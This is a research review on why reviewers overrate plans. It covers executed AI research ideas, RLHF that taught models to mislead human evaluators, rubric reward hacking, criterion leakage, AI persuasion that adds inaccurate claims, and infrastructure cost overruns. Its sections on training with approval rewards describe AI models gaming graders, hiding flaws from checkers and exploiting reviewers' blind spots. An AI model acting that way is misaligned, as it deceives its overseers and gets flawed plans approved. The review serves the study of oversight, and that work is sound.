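| Ghosh and colleagues | Unstated context; length, through irrelevant steps | Each type of error appeared in a different task |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Unstated context; length of the record; checkable steps | Few participants, and different questions for each display |
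| Dissanayake and colleagues | Checkable steps; consequences outside the reviewer's field, through programming skill | Code instead of plans, and few beginners or experts |

None of the four experiments varied reversibility or novelty. *Plan-Then-Execute* came closest to testing reversibility, because it let people supervise the execution and redo a step that had gone wrong. This arrangement helped with the Japan trip, but the study did not compare it with a task that nobody could undo.

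In two of the four experiments, the researchers planted the errors, and in the other two, the errors were ordinary mistakes by AI models. No planner had learned from earlier reviews which errors people overlook, a limit that matters more for persuasive planners. Khan and colleagues came closer to testing this in their debate experiments by selecting the most persuasive arguments, but their judges were answering questions about stories, not approving plans.

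Selection could greatly reduce the share of errors that reviewers catch, because some errors are much harder to find than others. In the coding experiment, people fixed 75% of the defects involving refunds but only 8% of those in a task about class timetables, where the program wrongly merged classes that ran back to back. Suppose a planner starts with equal numbers of the six silent defects from that experiment, and reviewers catch each one at the rate that Dissanayake and colleagues observed. After each round, the planner drops the defects that reviewers caught and reuses the ones they missed, in the proportions in which they got through. Reviewers would catch about 40% of the defects at first, 18% after five rounds of selection and 11% after ten, without becoming any less careful.

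Real reviewers might improve over those rounds, as participants did after seeing their results, but only if they found out in time which approved plans had failed.

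## Studies that carried out the plans after rating them

For small projects in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, researchers can realistically carry out plans just to see how well reviewers judged them, because one researcher can try out an idea in a few months.

### Forty-three research ideas

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) came closest to measuring an approval gap for plans. It built on an earlier study by the same researchers, in which experts rated written research ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI system had produced them. The experts judged the AI ideas significantly more novel and gave them higher average scores for excitement and expected effectiveness. Each idea was a plan with a problem, a method and a list of experiments.

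For the follow-up, 43 researchers each carried out one idea. Each researcher named the topics they knew and was randomly assigned an idea within those topics, so 19 had a human idea and 24 had an AI idea. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and handed in their code and a short paper. They could change details of the experiments, such as the data, but not the method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Both rounds of review used a scale from 1 to 10.

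| Score | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

If *A* is expected effectiveness and *V* is effectiveness after the experiments, reviewers overrated the AI ideas by 1.88 points and the human ideas by 0.05. On the second review form, a 6 meant noticeable improvements over existing methods in some tests, and a 3 meant mostly no improvement. The AI ideas fell from the first level to a little above the second.

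After execution, the AI ideas scored lower than the human ideas on all four measures, but none of the differences was statistically significant when each idea counted once. If all 181 reviews count separately, the human ideas score significantly higher on every measure except novelty. However, four or five reviews of one project are better evidence about that project than about AI ideas in general.

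The difference between the two drops was significant on every measure. For effectiveness it was 1.83 points, the sum of the AI ideas' lead before execution (1.17) and their deficit afterwards (0.66), so nearly two-thirds of it comes from the reviewers' initial preference for the AI ideas. The study is good evidence that this preference was mistaken, but much weaker evidence that the AI ideas were worse.

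Si and colleagues explain the clearer result differently. They argue that comparing each idea with itself removes the large differences in quality between ideas. But if scores are about equally spread out before and after, subtracting one from the other reduces the noise only when the two correlate above 0.5. The correlations in their appendix are far lower:

| | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
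|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI ideas | −0.02 | −0.32 | 0.17 | −0.09 |
| Human ideas | −0.08 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

The AI ideas that reviewers found most exciting on paper tended to be rated less exciting after they were carried out, but with 24 ideas, a correlation that far from zero would occur by chance about one time in eight. For effectiveness, the true correlation between ratings before and after could plausibly be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.54. These results don't suggest that reviewers could tell which ideas would work.

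A funding committee would pick the ideas with the highest scores, whereas Si and colleagues chose theirs at random. With a correlation of 0.17, an AI idea rated one standard deviation above average before it was carried out would be expected to score only 0.17 standard deviations above average afterwards. The approval gap for the ideas the committee picked would therefore be larger than 1.88.

The correlations are weak partly because reviewers disagree with each other. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the rating study's scores are split into two halves, the halves correlate at only 0.26 for novelty and 0.12 for feasibility. Ratings that noisy can't predict much, but random disagreement should raise some scores and lower others, so it doesn't explain why reviewers overrated the AI ideas as a group. The shared error *b(x)* seems a more likely explanation.

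### What reviewers could not see on paper

Si and colleagues sorted the reviewers' comments from both rounds by subject. The largest change was that reviewers of finished projects knew whether the method worked. Reviewers of written ideas often assumed it would when they scored them. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. After another AI idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", was carried out, a reviewer gave it a low overall score because it was hardly better than asking the model to be empathetic.

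Once the plans had been carried out, reviewers also noticed weaknesses that had been visible, in principle, from the start. They complained that one project compared its method only with the simplest alternatives, and that another was very expensive to run. Reviewers had almost entirely overlooked such points when rating the written plans. These are examples of unstated context, since a plan can list two weak competitors without mentioning stronger ones.

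Some errors were easy to check for. One AI idea relied on a dataset that does not exist, and another on two datasets that lacked the information its experiments needed. The researchers who carried out these ideas had to discover the errors, because they couldn't run the experiments without the data. A step that is easy to check therefore protects a reviewer only if someone checks it, and people are more likely to check when they have to do the work themselves.

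Some AI ideas also promised expensive human evaluations that were dropped when the projects were carried out. One, "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", proposed having native speakers of several languages rate the results, which a reviewer of the written idea called a potential major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticized the lack of human evaluation. The same substitution happened in six of the 24 AI projects and in none of the human ones. Si and colleagues conclude that people were better at planning experiments that fit into three months.

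A planner can gain approval this way by promising checks that nobody will pay for. The hospital's plan might promise that pharmacists will compare every patient's allergies by hand, and staff might later only count the records. But such promises explain little of the overall drop, because the AI ideas' effectiveness score still fell by 1.92 points without those six ideas.

Researchers had to add or change the wording of prompts 13 times in the 19 human projects and only 7 times in the 24 AI projects, so the AI plans were not simply vaguer. An AI plan can be specific about wording and still omit the comparison that would show whether the method works. The study probably understates the harm from vagueness, though, because Si and colleagues excluded one idea so vague that the researcher had to invent the method.

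The fall in novelty is harder to explain. The method was the same in both rounds, yet the AI ideas lost a point for novelty and the human ideas lost almost nothing. Ideas whose effectiveness scores fell tended to lose novelty points too (the changes correlated at 0.43), so reviewers may find an idea less original once it has worked less well than they expected. Their novelty scores for a written plan may partly reflect hope that the idea will work.

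More novel ideas can also be less feasible. Yu and colleagues ran the rating study's idea generator with two newer models and had AI judges score its ideas alongside those of four other systems. With both models, its ideas had the lowest average feasibility and the highest or second-highest originality. These scores again rate the written ideas, not the results of carrying them out, but they suggest that the trade-off persists in models newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which generated the original AI ideas.

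### Other explanations for the drop

The AI ideas had been through more selection than the human ones. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) reports that the AI system generated 4,000 seed ideas for each topic and then ranked candidates in a tournament. The AI ideas may therefore have looked good to reviewers partly because the process kept those rated highly by a model whose ratings resemble theirs. This makes the study more relevant to persuasive planners, but the result may reflect the selection as much as whether an AI or a human wrote the ideas.

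Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to fall on a second measurement, probably contributed as well. Drawing the ideas at random limits this effect, because they weren't picked for their high ratings, but the draw may still have favoured the AI ideas by chance. In the original rating study, the researchers emphasized a significant difference in novelty, whereas in the smaller set of executed ideas the AI ideas led significantly on all four measures. If part of that lead was due to chance, regression to the mean would explain part of the later drop.

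Researchers spent 94 hours on average carrying out AI ideas and 113 carrying out human ideas, which may have lowered the AI ideas' scores. However, reviewers rated the code equally good for both groups and the projects about equally faithful to the original plans.

The scope is narrow because the study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model far weaker than those of late 2026, and every idea was a new way of prompting a language model. Most importantly, Si and colleagues observed the six features but did not vary them. The AI ideas differed from the human ones in novelty, ambition and style at once, so comparing the two groups cannot show how much any one of these misled reviewers.

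### Predicting which of two ideas will work

In a simpler test, people choose between two ideas whose results the researchers already know. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave 25 NLP experts 45 such pairs, with the results removed. Five experts judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each. Their majority vote was right for 22 pairs (48.9%), about the same as chance. Choosing the best expert for each topic in hindsight raised accuracy only to 60%.

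Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search the literature. It was right 29 times (64.4%), and 77% of the time on the full set of 1,585 pairs, which covered more fields. Leading models of the time without this training did no better than chance under a strict rule that counted an answer as wrong if it changed when the order of the ideas was reversed.

Wen and colleagues found that mathematically complex ideas often misled experts when the simpler idea was better. The trained model was less susceptible to this error. A planner who wants experts' approval therefore has a reason to add mathematics, whether or not the method needs it.

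*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar result with a much smaller model. After training on past outcomes, the model picked the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. The written ideas must therefore contain some information about which will succeed, and a reviewer can learn to use it from a large record of outcomes. Few reviewers have such a record; the head of IT may see a dozen migrations in a career and never see how the rejected plans would have turned out.

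It is less clear how well such a predictor works on new plans. Wen and colleagues tested theirs on 33 comparisons from the unpublished projects that Si and colleagues had commissioned. It was right in 21, which could easily happen by guessing. Each comparison set a new idea against an existing method, so a rule that always picked the existing method would also do well if most new ideas fail.

AI reviewers without this training tend to approve too much. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) extracted plans from machine learning papers, left out the results, and asked 12 models whether each plan's experiments could test its hypothesis. On average, the models approved 74% of the plans that the papers' original reviewers had considered unsound. Telling the models to be strict reduced this to 20%, but they then approved only 36% of the sound plans. In a separate test, the researchers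 altered sound plans by inserting experiments that plainly did not match the hypothesis, and GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. AI reviewers can therefore catch a blatant mismatch but still miss subtler flaws, which a persuasive planner would be more likely to leave in.

Presentation affects approval too, though length seems to matter only a little. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts compared AI-written proposals from systems of similar overall standing and preferred the longer one 53 to 59% of the time, depending on the criterion. Their overall verdicts tracked how specific a proposal was. Li and Chen found that polishing the text can be enough to win approval. They paired 26 ideas that researchers had carried out with untested rewrites, and a judge who saw only the text preferred the rewrite in ten cases. Some of those rewrites may have been better, but the judge had no evidence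 of that.

### Letting machines carry out the plans

People are slow to carry out research ideas, so researchers have begun to automate the work. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that turns written ideas into code and runs them. Three models proposed thousands of ideas for two tasks. One task was to improve a method for training a small model in mathematics, from a baseline accuracy of 48.0%.

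In the mathematics task, ideas that changed the method averaged between 44.5% and 46.5%, depending on which model proposed them, so the typical idea did worse than the starting point. The best ones reached 60 to 67%. The pattern was the same in the second task, training a language model from scratch. There, ideas that only adjusted existing settings stayed closer to the starting point on average, which was not generally true in the mathematics task. In five of the six combinations of task and model, the best adjustment of settings did no better than the best change of method.

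These results partly fit the earlier suggestion that novel plans include more disasters and more breakthroughs. But nobody rated these ideas beforehand, so the experiment measures *V* without *A* and can't show whether reviewers would have approved the disasters.

Models can exploit automated execution too. While developing the system, the researchers several times caught models proposing changes that let the program see the text it was supposed to predict. They also trained a model on the real results of its ideas. Its average result improved but its best did not, because it increasingly proposed the same two safe ideas. These made up 51 of 128 ideas at the start and 119 of 128 by the end.

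*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested much newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each model read a recent NLP paper, proposed five small experiments and ranked them. Other AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, and three AI auditors judged the experiments' value from the results. The proposer's top-ranked experiment was also the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But picking the experiment that the model had written down first worked about as well.

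Unlike the human reviewers, who favoured novelty, the AI judges in this study favoured obvious next steps when they ranked experiments before seeing results. Their first choices were original ideas less often than random picks would have been. A planner facing an AI reviewer may therefore gain more by making a plan look familiar than new.

Kanke also compared each proposer's forecasts with those of a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the written plans. The proposer had also searched the literature and read the code, but its forecasts were not measurably better. Here the proposer seemed to know little about its chances that wasn't in the plan. This may be because the plans had to be complete enough for another agent to carry out. The hospital could likewise require a plan that a different contractor could follow. However, Kanke's labels all come from AI systems,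 and the study included no human ideas for comparison.

Early ratings of a plan sometimes hold up after it is tested. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), an automated system ran preliminary experiments on 40 AI-written ideas, and AI judges still preferred the ideas from the paper's own method afterwards. But the system revised the ideas as it worked, and many shifted towards one familiar subject, so the judges were partly assessing different plans from the original ones.

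### Short trials compared with more careful reading

Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, measured how much a trial run helps models predict results, compared with reading alone. They asked models which program in each of 1,000 pairs would lead to the better result. AI agents had written and run these machine learning programs. The models saw the plans, the code and the scores of earlier attempts.

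| What the reviewer could do | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Guess | 50% |
| Read, using one model | 65–67% |
| Read, combining three models' reasoning | 69% |
| Run experiments for 5 minutes | 79% |
| Run experiments for 30 minutes | 83% |
| Run experiments for 4 hours | 84% |

Adding two more readers raised accuracy only about two percentage points above that of the best single reader, probably because the readers made many of the same errors. Five minutes of experiments raised it by about eleven points. Most of the benefit of experiments came early, so a reviewer may not need to run them for long.

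The advantage was smaller in live use, where a weaker model chose among 15 candidates at each step. Choosing at random gave an average score of 0.684, choosing by reading the candidates gave 0.711, and choosing by five-minute trials gave 0.729. Running every candidate in full and keeping the best at each step would have given 0.748. None of the candidates came from a planner trained to get past the trials.

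A trial can also mislead reviewers if it leaves out something the full plan depends on. To save time, the models often ran simplified versions of the programs. Their choices were more accurate when they trained on all the data than on a sample, and much less accurate when they removed parts of the training procedure that the full programs depended on. A hospital that tests the conversion tool on 500 records could make the same mistake by choosing patients who have no free-text allergies.

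## What AI planners learn when approval is the reward

Developers can train a planner directly on a reviewer's verdicts, which makes it more likely to write the kinds of plans that were approved before. A plan earns the same reward whether it was approved because it was good or because its flaws were hard to see, so training can make both kinds of plan more common.

### Training on human approval

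*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small language models on question answering and programming. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the method that Lang and colleagues analysed in theory. In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a second model that imitated human judgments, either of similar arguments or of ordinary chatbot replies. In the second task, the model wrote a program and was rewarded if it passed the problem's two simplest tests. A pilot study had shown that people check programs similarly, with two or three simple tests.

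Forty-five people then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes to check each answer and ten to check each program, and they were paid more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
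| Questions, preferences among chatbot replies | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of problems can't explain the rise in false approvals. In the first row, people judging the trained model's answers were wrong more than half the time.

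As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the same models with a reward for true correctness. The outputs became correct more often, and false approvals rose far less than under the approval reward. This suggests that the approval reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the larger rise. The control is less informative for the question-answering task, because its reward depended only on the chosen answer and not on how well the model argued for it.

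The trained model misled people with wrong programs that had more tangled logic and fewer helper functions (named parts that each do one job). People who couldn't follow a program had to rely on their own tests, and the trained model's wrong programs often passed all of them. In one pair of wrong programs, people caught the mistake in the original model's program, which passed 58% of the full set of tests, but missed the mistake in the trained model's, which passed only 27%. Training had unintentionally removed steps that people could check. People also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain why they were misled.

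### Training a planner on rubrics

Collecting human verdicts is slow, so developers often have an AI model grade outputs against a *rubric*, a list of criteria. A rubric might also be harder to exploit than an overall impression, because it divides one large judgment into small ones. Goel, Hazra and colleagues used rubrics to train a writer of research plans in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025). Their method works as follows:

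1. One model reads a published paper and writes up to three research goals that the researchers might have started from. For each goal, it also writes 15 criteria that a valid plan must meet and a reference plan based on the paper.
2. A second model cuts the criteria to ten and keeps the best goal from each paper.
3. The planner, a version of the language model Qwen3, sees only the goal and writes eight plans.
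4. A frozen copy of the planner, as it was before training, grades each plan with the criteria and the reference plan in view. For every criterion, it finds the relevant part of the plan and lists which of seven general guidelines that part breaks. The guidelines ask for specific detail and reasonable cost, for example. The plan meets the criterion only if the list is empty.
5. The plan's score is the fraction of criteria it meets. Training makes the planner more likely to write plans like those that scored above the average of the eight.

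The hidden rubric gives the grader an advantage over the planner. A model that wouldn't have thought of testing a method on several datasets can still check whether a plan includes this. But the grader is otherwise the same model, probably with much the same blind spots.

In early experiments, the plans grew much longer during training. Goel and colleagues say this happened because a longer plan is more likely to address any given criterion and because AI graders tend to favour longer text. They then limited the final plan to 750 words and subtracted a full point from the score of any plan that went over. The planner could still reason at any length beforehand.

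They then asked 25 machine learning experts to compare plans from the original and trained models for 100 goals. Three experts judged each goal and had 45 minutes per comparison, or 225 hours in all.

| What the experts compared | Trained model's plan preferred |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meeting the goal's requirements | 77.1% |
| Soundness of the experiments | 72.5% |
| Likely results if carried out | 73.4% |
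| Clarity about what to do | 43.7% |
| Feasibility, without needless steps | 36.4% |

The 70% is a share of individual comparisons, although the paper's abstract gives it as a share of goals. The experts also judged that the trained model's plans met 79.8% of the rubric's criteria, compared with 73.8% for the original model's. They were lenient, often counting a criterion as met when a plan addressed it only imperfectly.

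All three experts preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the original model's for two. If each expert had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model's plan, whatever the goal, the expected numbers would be about 34 and three. The experts therefore seem to have liked something the trained model's plans had in common, but there is little sign that they agreed about which particular plans were better.

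The experts may have been responding to real quality. They rated 84% of the criteria as necessary for a good plan, and they complained that the original model's plans were often vague or ignored stated constraints. But they may also have been responding to a convincing style. Training on medical papers improved the model's plans for machine learning by 15%, according to a panel of stronger AI graders. That gain could come from a general skill at planning or from a general way of writing that graders reward.

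Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the study can't fully separate better plans from more convincing ones. The experts' forecasts of results can't resolve this, because in the study that did carry out research ideas, such forecasts poorly predicted which would work. The low marks for feasibility are another reason for caution. The length limit kept the plans short, but they still became more complicated, perhaps because complexity was another way to satisfy the grader.

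### When the grader's scores rise faster than outside judgments

During training, Goel and colleagues also had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, grade the plans. Scores from the planner's own grader rose throughout, but Claude's stopped keeping pace after about 120 training steps. The gap was clearest on cost and effort, where the planner's grader gave rising scores and Claude gave falling ones. Later plans also contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues suspect was misleading the planner's grader.

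Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100 for their main results, so the experts judged plans from before the divergence. The study provides little evidence about how experts would react to a planner trained for longer. It also shows the value of an outside grader, since the training scores alone gave no reason to stop. They point out that developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to use as a grader.

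Another comparison raises doubts about what the score measures. According to Claude, a smaller planner's plans met 29.7% of criteria, while the reference plans, drawn from completed research, met 24.1%. Goel and colleagues say the model that summarized the papers left out important details. That is a reasonable explanation, but it means that a method with published results can score below an untried one because its summary omits details.

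In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a rising score was undeserved. They trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong AI grader. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the grader had newly accepted as met and calculated the share that three leading models all rejected. With the weak grader, that share rose from 39% to 65% for medical questions and from 63% to 75% for science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

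Weak and strong graders made the same three common mistakes in similar proportions. In 36% of cases, a criterion had several parts and the grader accepted an answer that met only some of them. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer hadn't stated, often by inferring it from context. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require an outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric, relative to how likely it was with it. This relative likelihood stopped rising at about the same time as the answers stopped improving.

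A better grader doesn't help with things the rubric leaves out. The three leading models compared medical answers from an untrained model and one trained with the strong grader. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, but without it they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long, and the judges rated them more complete but less accurate and less relevant. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and 9% was for being correct or avoiding something.

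The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated. The judges without a rubric were told to score a short, accurate answer above a long list with several errors, so they were looking for the faults that training had produced. Still, all three rated the trained model's answers as less accurate.

### How a total score hides a serious flaw

The usual way to combine criteria makes this problem worse. If *s* is 1 for a criterion that a plan meets and 0 otherwise, and *w* is the criterion's weight, the approval score is

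$$A = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose the hospital uses ten equally weighted criteria. The switch-over plan meets nine and fails only the one about free-text allergies, so it scores 0.9. The staged plan meets that criterion but omits a training schedule and a list of contacts, so it scores 0.8 and loses. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this weakness in rubric training, where a model can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. The hospital could instead group criteria and give credit only when a plan meets the whole group, or it could make the allergy criterion a condition of approval.

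Other proposals try to make the rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so the list the model is optimized for keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the criteria before training.

### Credit for restating the question

A planner can also earn credit by repeating what the reviewer asked for. One of Goel and colleagues' research goals asks for a "fully automated" way to improve the instructions that language models read before using software tools, and the first criterion in its rubric is that the method be fully automated. A planner could try to meet this criterion just by writing that its method is fully automated.

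Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, call this *criterion leakage*. They had a language model judge which criteria it could infer from the question alone. The share of such criteria in Goel and colleagues' datasets was 31.3% for machine learning papers and 34.1% for papers from a wider range of fields, compared with 11.9% to 19.2% in three other collections of rubrics. Wang and colleagues reduced the share to 3.7% in their own training data by writing the questions from each paper's goal and background, and the reference answers from its method and experiments.

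These figures count the criteria a planner could target by paraphrasing, but they don't measure how often paraphrasing would work. Paraphrasing alone might not have satisfied Goel and colleagues' grader, which was supposed to reject claims that lacked detail or justification. A leaked criterion can also be sensible, since a plan should meet the stated requirements. In three-way comparisons, an AI judge chose plans from the planner trained on Wang and colleagues' data 58.1% of the time, compared with 28.2% for a planner trained on other rubrics. But the datasets differed in more than leakage, and again nobody carried out the plans.

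The hospital should ask for evidence that a bidder can't copy from the invitation. If the invitation says that no clinical data may be lost, every bidder will promise that. A hidden criterion about free text would test whether bidders had thought of the problem themselves, because publishing it would alert them to the problem.

### What AI reviewers prefer

AI reviewers have preferences that a planner could exploit even without access to their rubric. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a scientific conference in which AI reviewers scored 100 papers by people and 100 by an AI system on the same topics. The AI system predicted the results of its experiments instead of running them, and wrote up the predictions.

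The AI reviewers accepted 78% of the AI papers and 49% of the human ones. When they scored two papers on the same topic, the AI paper scored higher 66% of the time and the human paper 26%. People disagreed with them about the 15 pairs with the largest score differences, preferring the human paper in 56.7% of judgments and the AI paper in 33.3%. That sample is small, and the AI reviewers are most likely to have erred on those pairs, so people might disagree with them less about the rest.

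Li and colleagues found the clearest evidence that style mattered when they had a language model reword human-written papers, with instructions to keep the content the same. Rewording 40% of the text raised the average score from 5.69 to 5.94, just below the 6 needed for acceptance. Length can't explain the preference for AI papers, because they were shorter than the human ones. A planner that writes for an AI reviewer may therefore gain from length in one setting and from concise, varied prose in another.

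Human-written papers also scored lower when their abstracts contained more words about topics such as risk, bias and limitations. This is only a correlation, and it concerns papers about those topics, not authors who admit weaknesses in their own work. But Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI reviewers gave too much weight to limitations authors disclosed. If reviewers of plans do the same, a bidder who lists what might go wrong will score lower than one who doesn't, and training on those scores will teach planners to leave out more context.

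### Persuading people with more claims

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 language models could change people's minds on political issues, in conversations with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Of eight strategies, presenting facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be persuasive. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true.

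In some conversations, the model sent whichever of at least 12 possible replies a second model predicted would be most persuasive. With open models, this selection raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training produced about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of about six claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A person in one of those conversations would therefore read six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one, along with many more accurate ones.

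The false claims seem to have been a by-product. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Rewarding a planner for persuasion may therefore encourage it to add claims without encouraging it to check them.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled people, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but AI still moved opinion 4.6 points more than they did. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with a professional fundraiser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, compared with about 21 pence for talking with AI.

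The AI's advantage over the debaters disappeared when it had to reply as briefly and slowly as they did. Its replies had averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for a debater, and the restriction cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. People were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

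### From conversations to written plans

A written plan is probably less persuasive than a conversation. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with an AI was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by an AI. The results apply more directly when a reviewer questions the planner. If the hospital interviews its bidders by chat, an AI could answer each doubt immediately with a dozen new claims. The hospital could instead ask for written answers and give someone time to check them before it decides.

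The experiments' implications for a plan's length are less clear. The 2026 restriction made the AI both briefer and slower, so it doesn't show which change mattered, and people reading a plan can set their own pace. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, so a page limit may achieve little if planners fit more claims onto each page.

The people in these experiments gave opinions on questions that often had no correct answer, and nobody had asked them to look for errors. A head of IT has more reason to be careful. But Wen and colleagues paid people for correct verdicts and let them run the programs, and training the AI still made them approve more wrong programs. Knowledge of the subject offers some protection. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew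 more. A reviewer may therefore be easier to persuade about effects outside their field, although knowing about a political issue is not the same as professional expertise.

Most of the AI's effect on opinion faded with time, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. That does little to protect a reviewer who approves a plan soon after reading it, because by the time the head of IT starts to doubt the switch-over plan, the hospital will have turned off the old system.

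## Records of building projects, grants, investments and job bids

Builders, company founders, scientists and freelancers compete for approval of their plans, and some leave records of what they promised and what happened. However, the plans' features were not assigned at random, and outcomes usually exist only for the plans that won.

### Large building projects

*Survival of the Un-fittest* (Flyvbjerg, 2013) compares forecasts with results for transport projects around the world, using costs for 258 projects and traffic figures for 208. Nine in ten projects cost more than planned. Adjusted for inflation and measured from the decision to build, the average overrun was 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads. On average, rail lines carried 51.4% fewer passengers than forecast, while roads carried 9.5% more traffic.

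These averages give a rough idea of the approval gap. Suppose a rail line and a road are each forecast to bring benefits worth twice their cost, and benefits rise in proportion to traffic. A reviewer comparing the forecasts would think the projects equally good. With average errors, though, the road returns about 1.8 times its cost and the rail line about 0.7 times. Overspending doesn't usually buy extra benefits. According to Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (2021), Flyvbjerg and Bester found that the types of investment with large cost overruns also tend to have large benefit shortfalls.

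Flyvbjerg argues that competition for limited funds favours bad projects, because a project looks better if its promoter understates the costs and overstates the benefits. Other things being equal, the projects with the most distorted forecasts win funding, and these projects then disappoint the most.

### Modular and one-off projects

Overruns vary greatly between types of project. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, compared 11,011 projects of 23 types, including these:

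| Type of project | Number | Average overrun | Share that overran by more than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |

They attribute the pattern to modularity. A *module* is a unit whose parts depend closely on each other but only loosely on other units. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, so a fault in one rarely affects the rest, and builders get better with repetition. Most nuclear plants are one-off designs in which a change to one part can force changes to many others.

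The comparison is suggestive, but Flyvbjerg and colleagues did not measure how modular each type of project is. They noticed the pattern in the table of overruns, and the four types they classed as modular were the four with the lowest overruns. If the overruns influenced that classification, the comparison is partly circular.

Size could also explain some of the difference. Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects* describes a study in which the average solar project had a capacity of 39 megawatts and the average nuclear plant 987, and overruns were lower for the smaller types. CleanTechnica's *Investment risk for energy infrastructure construction is highest for nuclear power plants* (2025) summarizes another study, which found that energy projects above 1,561 megawatts had a significantly higher risk of rising costs. But size is probably not the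 whole explanation, because the thermal plants in the first study averaged 710 megawatts, not far below nuclear, yet fossil-fuel plants in the 2026 database overran by only 18%.

Missing projects may also affect the comparison. Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles* points out that Flyvbjerg's database includes only completed projects, so it leaves out any that ran so far over budget that their owners abandoned them.

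Modularity combines several of the six features. A reviewer can inspect one panel of a solar farm and learn about the others, which makes the steps checkable. The technology is also familiar, and the owner can often stop halfway and still have a working solar farm. The records can't show which of these advantages matters most.

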